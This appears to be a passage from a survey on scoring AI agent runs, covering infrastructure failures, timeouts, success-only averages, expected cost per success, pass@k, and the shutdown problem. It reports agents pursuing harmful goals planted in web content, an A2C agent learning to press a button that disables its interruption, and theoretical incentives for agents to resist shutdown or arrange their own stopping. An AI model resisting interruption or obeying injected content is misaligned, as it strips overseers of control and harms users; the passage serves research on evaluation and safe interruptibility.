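Several training reports from 2026 describe attempts to separate the agent's failures from the system's. This is difficult because agents can break the systems they run on. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), which describes the sandboxes that DeepSeek uses for training, attributes some infrastructure failures to agents' ordinary commands and mistakes.

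Pu and colleagues trained a small model on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps in which the agent does tasks by writing and running Python code. They drop a run only if the server's own checks attribute the fault to the server, for example because a server process died or a different run used up the shared memory. If the agent writes an infinite loop or uses up its own memory allowance, the run scores 0. They drop the runs with server faults before calculating the group's mean and standard deviation, because the false zeros would otherwise affect the other runs' advantages. In the example of the eight runs, dropping them afterwards would give each success an advantage of +1.29 instead of +1.15.

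They acknowledge that the server's checks can be wrong. If a check wrongly attributes a crash to the server when the agent caused it, dropping the run favours the agent, as with action X. They didn't record how many runs they dropped or repeat the training with those runs scored as failures, so the size of any bias is unknown. A reliable server seemed to matter a great deal. Before they stabilised it, similar training runs stalled at about 47% of tasks completed, and comparable ones later reached 73–74%. These figures don't show how much of the gain came from fewer false zeros and how much from losing fewer runs.

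In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) made a similar distinction when they trained their OpenThoughts-Agent models. They left out runs with temporary network or sandbox errors, but gave 0 for timeouts, running out of memory and output that the software couldn't read. The agent had 30 minutes and about 2 GB of memory per run. These limits are part of the task if the agent will face similar ones in use, and scoring a timeout as 0 encourages it to finish in time.

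Their results show that looking only at completed runs can be misleading. After the agent was trained on short programming problems, its average score on completed runs fell from 0.652 to 0.541. But on a set of software tasks, its average over all runs, with timeouts and errors counted as 0, rose from 0.19 to 0.33. Raoof and colleagues explain that the trained agent finished many runs that would previously have timed out, and that these harder runs lowered the average for completed runs.

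Later in the same training, the agent's runs grew longer until about 80% of them timed out, and its average training score fell from a peak of 0.51 to 0.14. If the researchers had excluded the timed-out runs, the average would have covered only the remaining fifth and hidden much of the decline.

A crash can also score below 0. When Pu and colleagues trained a second model to repair software, they gave −0.2 to any run that crashed, timed out or produced no usable patch, and 0 to a patch that failed the tests. This scoring encourages the agent to submit something, so it would be a poor choice if users prefer no patch to a wrong one.

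*iCoder-27B* (2026), a report on a coding model for industrial use, describes a fixed list of system failures. The training system retries a run that fails for a listed reason and counts any other execution failure against the model. The developers introduced the list because the model had been learning from infrastructure failures as if it had caused them. A short list limits how often the system wrongly excuses the model, but system faults missing from the list still count against the model.

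Some runs can't be scored, and the iCoder system leaves them out of the group. Giving them the group's mean score instead would exaggerate the differences between the other runs. Suppose that in a group of eight, two runs score 1, two score 0 and four have no score. With the unscored runs left out, the advantages are +1 and −1. Giving the unscored runs 0.5 keeps the mean the same but lowers the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.35, so the advantages of the scored runs become +1.41 and −1.41.

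In *ClawGym II*, Song, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained agents inside existing products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. They dropped runs with explicit sandbox failures, such as a failure to start or a connection error, and excluded them from the group's mean and standard deviation. The case for dropping a run is clearest when the sandbox doesn't start, because the agent hasn't done anything yet. It is less clear when a connection error occurs mid-run, since the agent's own commands may have overloaded the sandbox.

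Song and colleagues also discard runs whose records branch too many times, which is harder to defend. A record branches when, for example, the product asks the model to replace an invalid reply. Runs with too many branches have usually fallen into repeated or failed generation, and Song and colleagues accept losing some data to keep corrupted runs out of training. But that failure is often the agent's own, even when the run is also badly recorded, and dropping the run removes a low score that would have discouraged that behavior.

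### Faults that nobody notices

A training system can drop a faulty run or score it as 0 only if it detects the fault. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026) describes how long detection can take. When the developers trained an earlier version of this coding model, scores often rose slowly or training collapsed. They suspected the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort adjusting it. When they examined a sample of early runs, they found that about 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox.

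Some of these failures were timeouts, which spoiled 6–7% of runs. The machines stored so many large sandbox images that their disks were about 95% full at peak times, and constantly clearing space slowed the sandboxes. Other failures produced no error. Settings from the training software overrode those of the sandbox, so the program that checked the agent's work sometimes returned the wrong result. This affected another 6–7% of runs. In the worst cases, one fault left the agent with empty observations for about 40 steps.

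After the repairs, the overall rate of sandbox errors fell from about 16% to below 2%, and training collapsed about a tenth as often. KAT-Coder's training compares each run's score with a critic's estimate of how well the run should go, instead of using group comparison. A false score distorts training under this method too, so the problem isn't specific to group comparison.

A fault can also mislead the agent during a run. Zhou and colleagues inserted an out-of-memory error into a software task. The model took it for a real memory problem in the task, changed its next action and missed the actual bug. Scoring that run as 0 would punish the agent for a reasonable response to false information, and so would keeping the run's final score if the error caused the agent to fail the task.

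Belayer restores such a run instead of dropping it. It periodically saves the sandbox's files and running programs, together with the conversation so far. If the sandbox fails, the agent continues from the last saved state. This was 1.5 to 3.5 times as fast as the usual way of recovering. It also keeps long runs in the group, whereas dropping every faulty run would remove long runs more often than short ones. But if the agent's own command caused the crash, restoring the sandbox gives the agent another chance without lowering its score, so action X would still look better than it is.

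### Resource limits and benchmark scores

Benchmarks raise the same problem, because people use their scores to compare models and a fault the model did not cause can lower its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic at first treated these amounts as strict limits, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability to do the task. The official leaderboard used a more lenient system.

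Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from the strict limits to no limits. The Claude model, the tasks and the harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) stayed the same.

| Resource limit | Runs with infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No clear difference |
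| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Increasing resources up to about three times the recommended amount prevented crashes but had little effect on the success rate. Most runs that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway. Anthropic concluded that extra resources in this range make the test more stable without making it easier.

Above that level, the test did become easier. Between the threefold limit and no limit, infrastructure errors fell by 1.6 percentage points but the success rate rose by almost 4, so preventing crashes can explain less than half of the increase. The rest came from approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages or running heavy test suites.

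In one task, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Under a tight limit, some agents run out of memory and crash before writing any of the solution, because they start by installing a large set of standard Python packages. Others write the necessary mathematics themselves and stay within the limit. The crash therefore depends on which approach the agent chose. Whether it should count as a failure depends on how much memory the agent will have in actual use.

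The experiment also shows why a benchmark shouldn't just drop crashed runs. Suppose an agent passes 50% of all runs under the strict limit, and 5.8% of them crash. Dropping the crashed runs raises its score to 53%. But if most of those runs would have failed anyway, its score on a stable system would be much closer to 50%.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems from real software projects. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and the success rate was 1.54 percentage points higher with five times the usual memory. The effect had the same direction in several Anthropic models, but the company hasn't rigorously tested other developers' models.

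Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify, for each task, the resources guaranteed to every run and a higher limit at which the system ends the run. The gap should be wide enough to prevent accidental crashes but narrow enough that it changes the score no more than chance would. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the guaranteed amount met this condition. Anthropic also advises scepticism about score differences of less than 3 points between models unless the test conditions are known to match.

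### Timeouts and discarded runs

Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found problems in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. In eight of them, the environment or its limits prevented even a correct solution from running reliably. They repaired the tasks and released the result as Terminal-Bench 2.1. Where resources were too tight, they set the limits to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and its tests needed. These limits make the task possible, though an agent may still fail through bad luck.

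One study of how agents fail kept only runs that ended in a pass, a wrong answer or a timeout. It excluded the other runs, about 27% of the total, which ended in ways such as sandbox crashes, login errors and interruptions at the model's provider. Suppose an agent passes 60% of the runs that remain. Its success rate over all runs would be 44% if every excluded run would have failed, and 71% if every one would have passed. The 60% is a fair estimate only if the faults had nothing to do with the agent or the difficulty of the task. That is plausible for a login error, but less so for a sandbox crash.

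Timed-out runs were kept and graded on whatever the agent had done by then, and 11.8% of them passed. An agent may, for example, finish the work and then spend the remaining time checking it. Scoring every timeout as 0 would have marked these passing runs as failures.

Timeouts were also common, accounting for more than half of failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Their share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI to 68% with Claude Code. Buchanan and colleagues raised the time limits to as much as 32 times the original. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard harness. The longer limit closed most of this gap and reduced a 30-point gap for GPT-5.4 mini to 5 points. Much of the apparent difference in ability was therefore a difference in speed. Speed matters to someone waiting for an answer, but a single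 score doesn't show whether an agent was too slow or couldn't do the task.

Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0. The maintainers ran the tasks with far more resources than necessary, then chose limits that didn't affect the results. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. Agents time out and hit errors less often than in version 3.0, and the remaining errors are mostly refusals by the model and replies that exceed the maximum length. Both come from the model's own behaviour, so the case for counting them as failures is stronger.

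Some differences in efficiency remain even with generous time limits. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 occasionally timed out, and its leaderboard run used 21.6 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. With an eight-hour limit, two agents can get the same score even if one takes far longer and costs much more.

The maintainers also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, including two that all the latest models solved every time and two that models refused to do. They introduced a numbering system that shows which old results are still valid. A change to the tasks or to the agent's resources raises the first number, and everyone has to run their agents again. A change to the grading raises the second number, and the maintainers only have to regrade the existing runs. A change to the documentation raises the third number, and the old scores remain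 valid.

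## What success-only measures leave out

Many benchmarks report an agent's speed or cost as well as its success rate, but average speed or cost only over the tasks the agent finished. These success-only averages can rank agents in the wrong order, even if no agent fails on purpose to improve its average and nobody has filtered out crashed runs.

### Averages over different tasks

Averaging time over only the tasks an agent finishes can make a worse agent look faster. Suppose two agents attempt ten easy tasks and ten hard ones. Agent 1 finishes each easy task in 5 minutes and fails all the hard ones. Agent 2 finishes everything, taking 4 minutes on each easy task and 20 on each hard one. Agent 1 averages 5 minutes per finished task, and agent 2 averages (10 × 4 + 10 × 20) / 20 = 12 minutes. Agent 2 is better on every task, but it looks less than half as fast because its average includes the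 hard tasks. Average quality can mislead in the same way, since an agent that finishes only easy tasks may do all of them well.

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *M-Plan* when they compared their agent, M-Plan, with an earlier one, HiPlan, on a set of planning problems.

| | HiPlan | M-Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 22.2% | 52.8% |
| Average steps, successful runs | 13.5 | 15.4 |
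| Average steps, all runs | 26.3 | 22.3 |
| Successful-run average ÷ success rate | 60.7 | 29.2 |
| All steps ÷ number of successes | 119 | 42 |

HiPlan's successful runs were shorter, but an agent with a low success rate may be finishing only the easier tasks. Liu and colleagues therefore divide the average number of steps in successful runs by the success rate, which puts M-Plan ahead. This assumes that failed runs take as many steps as successful ones. Their averages over all runs imply that failed runs took about 30 steps, roughly twice as many as successful ones. Counting failures at their full length, as in the last row, widens M-Plan's lead.

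The average length of all runs can also mislead, because an agent can fail quickly. In an online shopping test that Liu and colleagues also used, most failures came from buying the wrong item early, so a short average could reflect hasty mistakes. *EMPIRIC* (2026), which tests robot planners, reports the share of runs that solve every task within a given number of steps, so a failed run never raises the share, however early it ends.

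### Fairer comparisons

One fix is to compare the agents only on tasks that both finished. In the example, this leaves the ten easy tasks, on which agent 2 takes 4 minutes and agent 1 takes 5. But it excludes the hard tasks, where agent 2's advantage is greatest.

Grouping tasks by difficulty keeps the hard ones in the comparison, though two agents may still finish different tasks within a group. *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents* (2026) groups tasks by the length of a reference solution. On medium-length tasks, two versions of its agent each succeeded 11.9% of the time, but one averaged 21 steps per success and the other 44. With so few successes, some of that gap may exist because the two versions finished different tasks.

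Another fix is to report each agent's success rate with its average time: 50% and 5 minutes for agent 1, and 100% and 12 minutes for agent 2. Readers can then see that the averages cover different tasks, but not which agent is faster on a given task. Time is worth reporting even when success rates are equal, because a successful run can be wasteful. *RideWay* (2026) describes an agent that arranged an airport pickup but asked for the same address three times, even though the user had twice told it to handle the matter.

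The last fix is to divide the time spent on all tasks by the number finished. If agent 1 spends 15 minutes on each hard task before failing, it takes (50 + 150) / 10 = 20 minutes per finished task, against 12 for agent 2. But if agent 1 gives up on each hard task after 2 minutes, its average falls to 7 minutes and it looks faster again. Counting time spent on failures in the time per success is reliable only when the successes and failures are attempts at the same task.

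### Expected cost per success

For a single task, let E be the expected cost of getting one success by trying repeatedly. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, then

E = c / p

This is the same c/p that an agent subtracts from the value of success when it can retry without limit. Here c has to be the average cost of all attempts. If successful attempts cost s on average and failed ones cost u, then

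E = s + u × (1 − p) / p

because (1 − p)/p is the average number of failures before a success. A success-only average reports s and drops the second term.

The formula requires independent attempts and a way to check each result, because without a check nobody would know when to stop. If checking costs money, c should include that cost.

Researchers who compare optimisation programs have long used this measure. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, estimate it by drawing recorded runs at random until they draw a successful one, adding up the runtimes, and repeating this many times. They warn that the result may depend heavily on when the failing runs stop, because a program that abandons hopeless runs early spends less time on each failure.

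Pooling different tasks also distorts the figure. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 10% on another. Its overall success rate is 50%, which suggests a cost of 2c per success. But the first task costs 1.1c per success and the second 10c, an average of about 5.6c. *Automated Algorithm Selection on Continuous Black-Box Problems* (2017) calls it "very questionable" to pool even different versions of the same problem.

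If an agent can never do a task, p is 0 and the expected cost is infinite. To handle this, Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, calculate the cost for each problem separately and use the price of a human expert wherever the expert is cheaper. Suppose a person would take 40 minutes on each of the hard tasks, and a person's minute counts the same as an agent's. Completing all twenty tasks then takes an average of 22.5 minutes per task with agent 1, even if the hard ones go straight to the person, compared with 12 minutes with agent 2.

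### Cheap attempts at rare successes

The AI security company Irregular tests how well models can hack computer systems. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that evaluators should report expected cost per success because a low success rate can sound more reassuring than it should. It gives results for one leading model on two challenges.

| Challenge | Success rate | Cost per run | Cost per successful run | Expected cost per success |
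|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Network intrusion | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

A success rate of 1.7% suggests the model can't do the task, but many attackers could afford $224. The second challenge has the higher success rate but costs more than four times as much. The success-only costs are far too low because successful runs stop at the goal, while failed runs often continue to their limit.

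Irregular's case is strongest for attackers who can choose among many targets, try again and expect few consequences. It matters less when a failed attempt would alert the defenders or block the route, because the attacker then needs a high chance of succeeding within a few tries. The dollar figures also change as prices fall, and a skilled attacker may have better tools than the evaluators.

The measure omits the harm that failed attempts do to other people. At a success rate of 1.7%, there are about 58 failures for every success. If each failure disrupted a service and cost its owner $100, the victims would lose about $5,800 per success, none of which is included in the $224. The same applies to ordinary work. The coding agent that reorganises a live database fails 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43, times per success. Each failure does 60 worth of damage, or about 26 per success, which an invoice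 for computing time wouldn't include.

Irregular treats a task a model has never solved as a likely limit of its ability, but asks evaluators to state how much they spent trying, because a task still unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. The number of attempts matters for the same reason. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), which tests small coding agents, notes that a task with a 10% success rate has a 43% chance of remaining unsolved after eight runs. Its basic agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight runs. Modified versions later solved seven of those tasks, but the report doesn't attribute this to the modifications, because the basic agent might have done as well with more attempts.

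### Success at least once and success every time

If an agent attempts the same task k times independently, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

chance that all k attempts succeed = pᵏ

If an agent has a 0.7 probability of succeeding on each of five independent attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 0.998, and the probability that all five succeed is about 0.168. Researchers call these measures pass@k and pass^k, where k is the number of attempts.

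The chance of at least one success suits work in which someone can check the results and keep a good one, such as writing code that has to pass reliable tests. If nobody can tell good results from bad ones, five attempts are no better than one. This measure also suits defenders who want to know whether an attacker will eventually get in. The chance of succeeding every time suits work in which each failure hurts someone, such as processing refunds.

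Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured both across 60,000 runs. They combined three models with two harnesses and two randomness settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on 500 software tasks. The table gives results for two combinations, with k = 5, and shows what the formulas would give if every task had the agent's average success rate.

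| | Devstral-2 | DeepSWE-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate, single run | 63.5% | 34.4% |
| At least one success in five, measured | 76.2% | 52.9% |
| At least one success in five, from the average | 99.4% | 87.9% |
| Five successes in five, measured | 49.1% | 15.5% |
| Five successes in five, from the average | 10.3% | 0.5% |

The formulas are far off when applied to the average success rate because tasks differ in difficulty. If an agent always solved half of its tasks and never solved the rest, its average success rate and both of the other measures would be 50%, whatever the value of k. The formulas hold for individual tasks, so evaluators have to apply them to each task and then average the results.

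The study also shows that a single benchmark run is weak evidence of an agent's ability. Across ten identical runs, an agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the models' randomness to zero didn't remove the variation, because small numerical differences in how computers run a model can still change its output. In one pair of runs, the model wrote the same 93 tokens and then chose slightly different words. It went on to search a single file and put its change in the wrong place in one run, while in the other it searched the whole directory and fixed the problem. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a real improvement of 2 points in a typical agent takes about 9 runs of the benchmark, and detecting one of 1 point takes 36.

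The variation can be much larger on a single task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one agent's scores on the same task ranged from 0 to 0.679, although the software started in the same state each time.

*BARC-Bench* (2026) applies the every-time measure to safety. It gives agents ordinary requests that can lead them to do something harmful, and counts a task as safe only if all five attempts are free of violations. This is a sensible standard for an agent that many people will use. An agent that behaves safely in 99% of attempts has a 95% chance of completing five without a violation, but only a 37% chance of completing a hundred.

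### Harmful actions that fail

Designers of safety tests also have to decide how to score an agent that tries to do something harmful and fails. Suppose an action does 100 units of harm if it succeeds and 20 if it fails, and the agent has a 0.3 chance of succeeding. Scoring the attempt by its value given success, with the sign reversed, gives 100. Scoring it by realised harm gives 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44 on average. Counting only completed actions gives an average of 30, because it leaves out the harm done by failed attempts.

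The argument for scoring the attempt as 100 is that an agent that fails through lack of skill hasn't shown restraint. An agent that fails to delete a company's files because it clicked the wrong button may succeed after its next upgrade. However, realised harm is a better measure of the danger that the present version poses.

Some benchmarks report both whether an agent intended risky behaviour and whether the harmful result occurred. In *RiOSWorld*, Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave 492 risky computer tasks to agents built on ten models. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, and in others the danger came from a website or an email. A language model read each agent's reasoning and actions to judge whether the agent intended the risky behaviour, while a program checked whether the harmful result had occurred. On average, the agents showed the intention in 84.9% of runs and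 completed the harmful goal in 59.6%. These rates don't show how often agents cause harm in normal use, because Yang and colleagues favoured tasks that often led agents into risky behaviour.

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 864 cases in which an agent doing an ordinary job came across web content written to divert it to a harmful goal. Every agent attempted the harmful goal more often than it completed it. GPT-4o had an attempt rate of 92.5% and a completion rate of 66.2%, while OpenAI's Operator had rates of 14.1% and 7.6%.

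A second test used 50 cases in which attacks had worked especially often, and the agents had to find their own way to the harmful content. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much newer Claude Opus 4.6 each completed the harmful goal in 25 cases, so their scores would be equal if only completed harm counted. But Sonnet failed to complete the goal in the other 25 cases mostly because it lacked skill. It never reached the content in 15 of them, tried to complete the goal and failed in 7, and ignored the content in only 3. Opus 4.6 recognised the content as malicious in all 25 cases where it did no harm.

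The models released between those two support the argument for scoring attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 seldom got lost, and it completed the harmful goal in 38 of 46 cases. As Liao and colleagues point out, greater ability had removed the obstacles that kept weaker agents from doing harm. Opus 4.6 was even more capable but did less harm, so an old model's attempts suggest that its successors may do more harm, though they won't necessarily.

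An agent can also look safe because it does nothing relevant. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight phone-using agents on 700 moments from real app use when the next tap could do harm. They classified each response as a safe action, an unsafe action or a failure to do anything useful.

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | AutoGLM 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 62.0% | 19.0% |
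| Unsafe action | 10.4% | 9.5% |
| Nothing useful | 27.6% | 71.5% |

Counting only unsafe actions makes AutoGLM look slightly safer than Gemini, although Gemini took the safe action more than three times as often. Tang and colleagues also report the share of relevant actions that were safe, which is 86% for Gemini and 67% for AutoGLM. This share has the same weakness as a success-only average, because it leaves out the times when an agent failed to do anything relevant.

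Attempts are harder to measure than completed harm, because someone has to judge what the agent was trying to do. Agents in RiOSWorld sometimes clicked on an advertisement by accident while trying to close it, so harm can occur without intent. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) records attempts, execution and success separately in games that give models an incentive to deceive, betray or sabotage other players, and uses the attempt rate as its main measure. The study's reviewers found that models sometimes misunderstood the rules, which can make an innocent move look like an attempt.

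An agent may also fail to complete a harmful action because it stops partway. In *ANGLER* (2026), a test of web agents, one kind of malicious content drew agents in 52.4% of the time, but they completed the harmful goal only 17.1% of the time. Some of that gap may be due to agents abandoning the harmful path. Scoring every attempt at its full intended harm would give those agents no credit for stopping.

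## Leaving out the chance of being interrupted

An agent may also fail to finish an action because someone stops it. If the agent ranks actions by full expected value, a stop button is one more possible cause of failure, so the agent has a reason to disable it. Some safety researchers therefore propose leaving the chance of interruption out of the score while still counting other risks.

### The stop button

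Suppose finishing a task is worth 1 and being stopped is worth 0. There is a 50% chance that somebody will stop the agent, and the agent can disable the stop button beforehand, which subtracts 0.1 from its score.

| Action | Full expected value | Value given no interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 | 1 |
| Disable the button | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If finishing the task is worth v, the chance of being stopped is q, and disabling the button reduces the value by d, then disabling it raises the full expected value by q × v − d. An agent that maximises full expected value therefore disables the button when q × v is greater than d, and its incentive to do so grows with the value of the task. An agent that scores actions by their value given no interruption compares v with v − d, so it leaves the button alone whenever d is above zero.

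The example assumes that finishing is worth 1 even when a person wants to stop the agent. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that a request to stop is evidence that carrying on could do harm. Suppose people press the button only when finishing would be worth −1. Disabling it then has a full expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) − 0.1 = −0.1, compared with 0.5 for leaving it alone. This result depends on the agent counting the same things as harm that people do, so an agent that had learned the wrong goals could still gain by disabling the button.

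### Safe interruptibility

An agent can learn to avoid interruptions by trial and error, even if it has no concept of a stop button. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains on half of the robot's trips outside, and a person then has to shut it down and carry it indoors, so it gets no reward. A trip therefore yields 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

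Deleting interrupted runs from the training data is likely to introduce its own bias, as deleting runs that end in server faults can. Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour. While it lasts, the agent follows an interruption policy, such as standing still or stepping back from a cliff. The learning algorithm processes those actions as if the agent had chosen them itself.

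"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines an agent as safely interruptible if, however people interrupt it, the policy it learns approaches the best policy for a world without interruptions. The agent still has to explore, and it can't explore beyond a point where people always stop it. The system therefore ignores some interruptions at first, and the share that takes effect rises towards 100% over time. This is a drawback in a safety device, because interruptions are least reliable when the agent has learned least.

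### Q-learning and Sarsa

Whether an agent is safely interruptible depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate the value of each action in each state. After every step, the agent moves its estimate for the action it has just taken towards a target:

Q-learning target = reward + γ × (highest estimate for any action in the new state)

Sarsa target = reward + γ × (estimate for the action the agent actually takes next)

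Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If a person forces the agent's next action, Q-learning still uses the best action available, so the interruption doesn't lower the estimate. Sarsa uses the forced action, so the estimate falls if that action is poor.

Orseau and Armstrong prove the difference with a small example, which works like a choice between two rooms. Each step of work in room 1 pays 0.9. Moving to room 2 pays 1, and so does each step of work there. But half the time, a person sends the agent back from room 2, and that step pays nothing. With γ = 0.5, the agent's estimates in room 1 settle at these values:

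| Method | Stay in room 1 | Go to room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1.9 | 2 |
| Sarsa | 1.8 | 1.63 |

The Q-learning agent goes to room 2, as it would if nobody ever interrupted it. The Sarsa agent has correctly learned that room 2 yields less reward once interruptions are counted, so it stays in room 1 and avoids the place where people interrupt it.

Safe-Sarsa fixes Sarsa with a small change. When a person forces an action, Safe-Sarsa calculates its target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa are both safely interruptible if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. They left open whether all methods that adjust a policy directly can be made safely interruptible. These methods include the group comparison used to train many language-model agents.

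### The off-switch test

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tests this on a small grid. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal. The direct route passes through a square where the agent has a 50% chance of being stopped. If stopped, it stays there until the run ends after 100 steps, for a total of −100. The agent can disable the interruption by first making a short detour to a button.

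The test measures performance only on uninterrupted runs, where the detour wastes time. An agent called A2C, which learns from the actions of its current policy as Sarsa does, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, did not.

Rainbow's result depended on how the software recorded interrupted moves. When the system replaced the agent's move left with a move up, Rainbow had to record "up". If it had recorded "left", it would have learned that moving left often fails, and the risk of interruption would again have lowered the value it gave that move.

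Leike and colleagues warn that using their performance measure as a training objective could introduce a bias. An agent that maximised its average over uninterrupted runs could raise that average by having its worst runs interrupted, just as an agent scored on its value given success can raise its score by quitting. Q-learning avoids this bias because it keeps every step, including those from interrupted runs, and values the next state as if the agent were free to continue.

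### Several agents

An agent can also learn from interruptions to other agents. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes an example in which Adam and Bob ride in self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front. Adam often takes control and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is too close. Bob's car therefore learns to follow closely, and Adam no longer dares to brake, even on snow, although his brake still works.

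El Mhamdi and colleagues require that interruptions don't prevent exploration or change what an agent learns from a given state and set of actions. Q-learning meets this condition if each agent sees what all the others do and learns the value of every combination of actions. Q-learning isn't enough if each agent learns only about its own actions, because it then learns from the others' forced behaviour as if it were normal. If the agents can detect interruptions, removing the affected observations solves the problem. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that the remaining observations follow the same probabilities as experience without interruptions. This isn't generally true if designers delete whole runs.

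### Paying the agent for being stopped

These methods concern what an agent learns from past interruptions. An agent that plans ahead may foresee an interruption it has never experienced. Armstrong's proposal for such agents, utility indifference, adds a correction to the agent's score so that being stopped is worth as much as carrying on. If an action has an expected value of V when nobody stops the agent, and the chance of being stopped is q, its corrected value is

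(1 − q) × V + q × V = V

The chance of being stopped cancels out. In the stop-button example, leaving the button alone scores 1 and disabling it scores 0.9.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) discusses two problems that Nate Soares and colleagues found with this approach. The first is that the agent has no reason to keep the stop mechanism working. If the button breaks, q falls to 0 but the score is still V, so the agent won't use any resources to repair it.

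The second problem is "managing the news", which means arranging in advance to be stopped if things go badly, or to avoid being stopped if they go well. Suppose half of all tasks go badly, and finishing a task is worth 1 if it goes well and 0.2 if it goes badly. The average over runs that nobody stops is then 0.6. If the agent arranges to be stopped whenever a task goes badly, only the good runs are left in the average, which rises to 1. The agent would give up as much as 0.4 in value to make that arrangement.

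Thornley adds that such an agent plans as if it were certain to keep running, so it makes long-term investments even when people will almost certainly stop it before the investments produce a return.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs that last the same amount of time before shutdown. Under his definition, an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random.

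He argues that a competent agent with no preference between outcomes won't give anything up to change the odds between them. Somebody who likes all the ice cream flavours on a prize wheel equally won't bribe the shop to rig it. Similarly, an agent with no preference between short and long runs won't give anything up to make a long one more likely.

In one of his examples, an agent that cares only about making paperclips can either allow shutdown or resist it, using effort that could have made one more paperclip.

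| | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if shut down after one step | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shut down after two steps | 3 | 2 |
| Chance of shutdown after one step | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Full expected value | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Full expected value favours resisting shutdown. But at either run length, the agent makes one more paperclip if it allows shutdown, so Thornley's agent always allows it. It doesn't choose at random here, because both lengths are possible whichever action it takes.

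Sometimes one action is better for short runs and another for long ones. Under some further assumptions, the agent then scores each action by a weighted sum of its values for all possible run lengths, with fixed weights that the agent's actions can't change. Suppose the agent can earn $1 now, or invest, which earns nothing now and $3 in the next step if it is still running. If its designers set the weights at 0.9 for shutdown after the first step and 0.1 for shutdown after the second, taking the $1 scores 1 and investing scores 0.3. An agent that assumed it would never be stopped would always invest.

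The approaches therefore condition on different things:

| Approach | What the score assumes |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | The agent takes its best action at every later step |
| Utility indifference | Nobody stops the agent |
| Thornley's proposal | Shutdown comes at each possible time in turn, with fixed weights |

By contrast, Pollock's conditional policies keep the chance that the agent will be unable to act.

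Thornley acknowledges that his agents can still have reasons to resist. For example, the paperclip agent might take surviving an attempt to resist as evidence of its own power, and so expect to make 10 paperclips in that case instead of 2. With equal weights, resisting would then score 0 + 10 and allowing shutdown 1 + 3. Thornley replies that surviving with hardly any effort would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would put hardly any effort into resisting and would rarely succeed. His agents can also manage the news, meaning they act to get evidence of a good outcome rather than to cause one, but only if they can commit in advance, and a large enough downside would deter them.

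### Training and tests

To train such agents, designers can have an agent repeat the same task without remembering earlier rounds, and lower its reward for repeating a run length. The reward for collecting a coin is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

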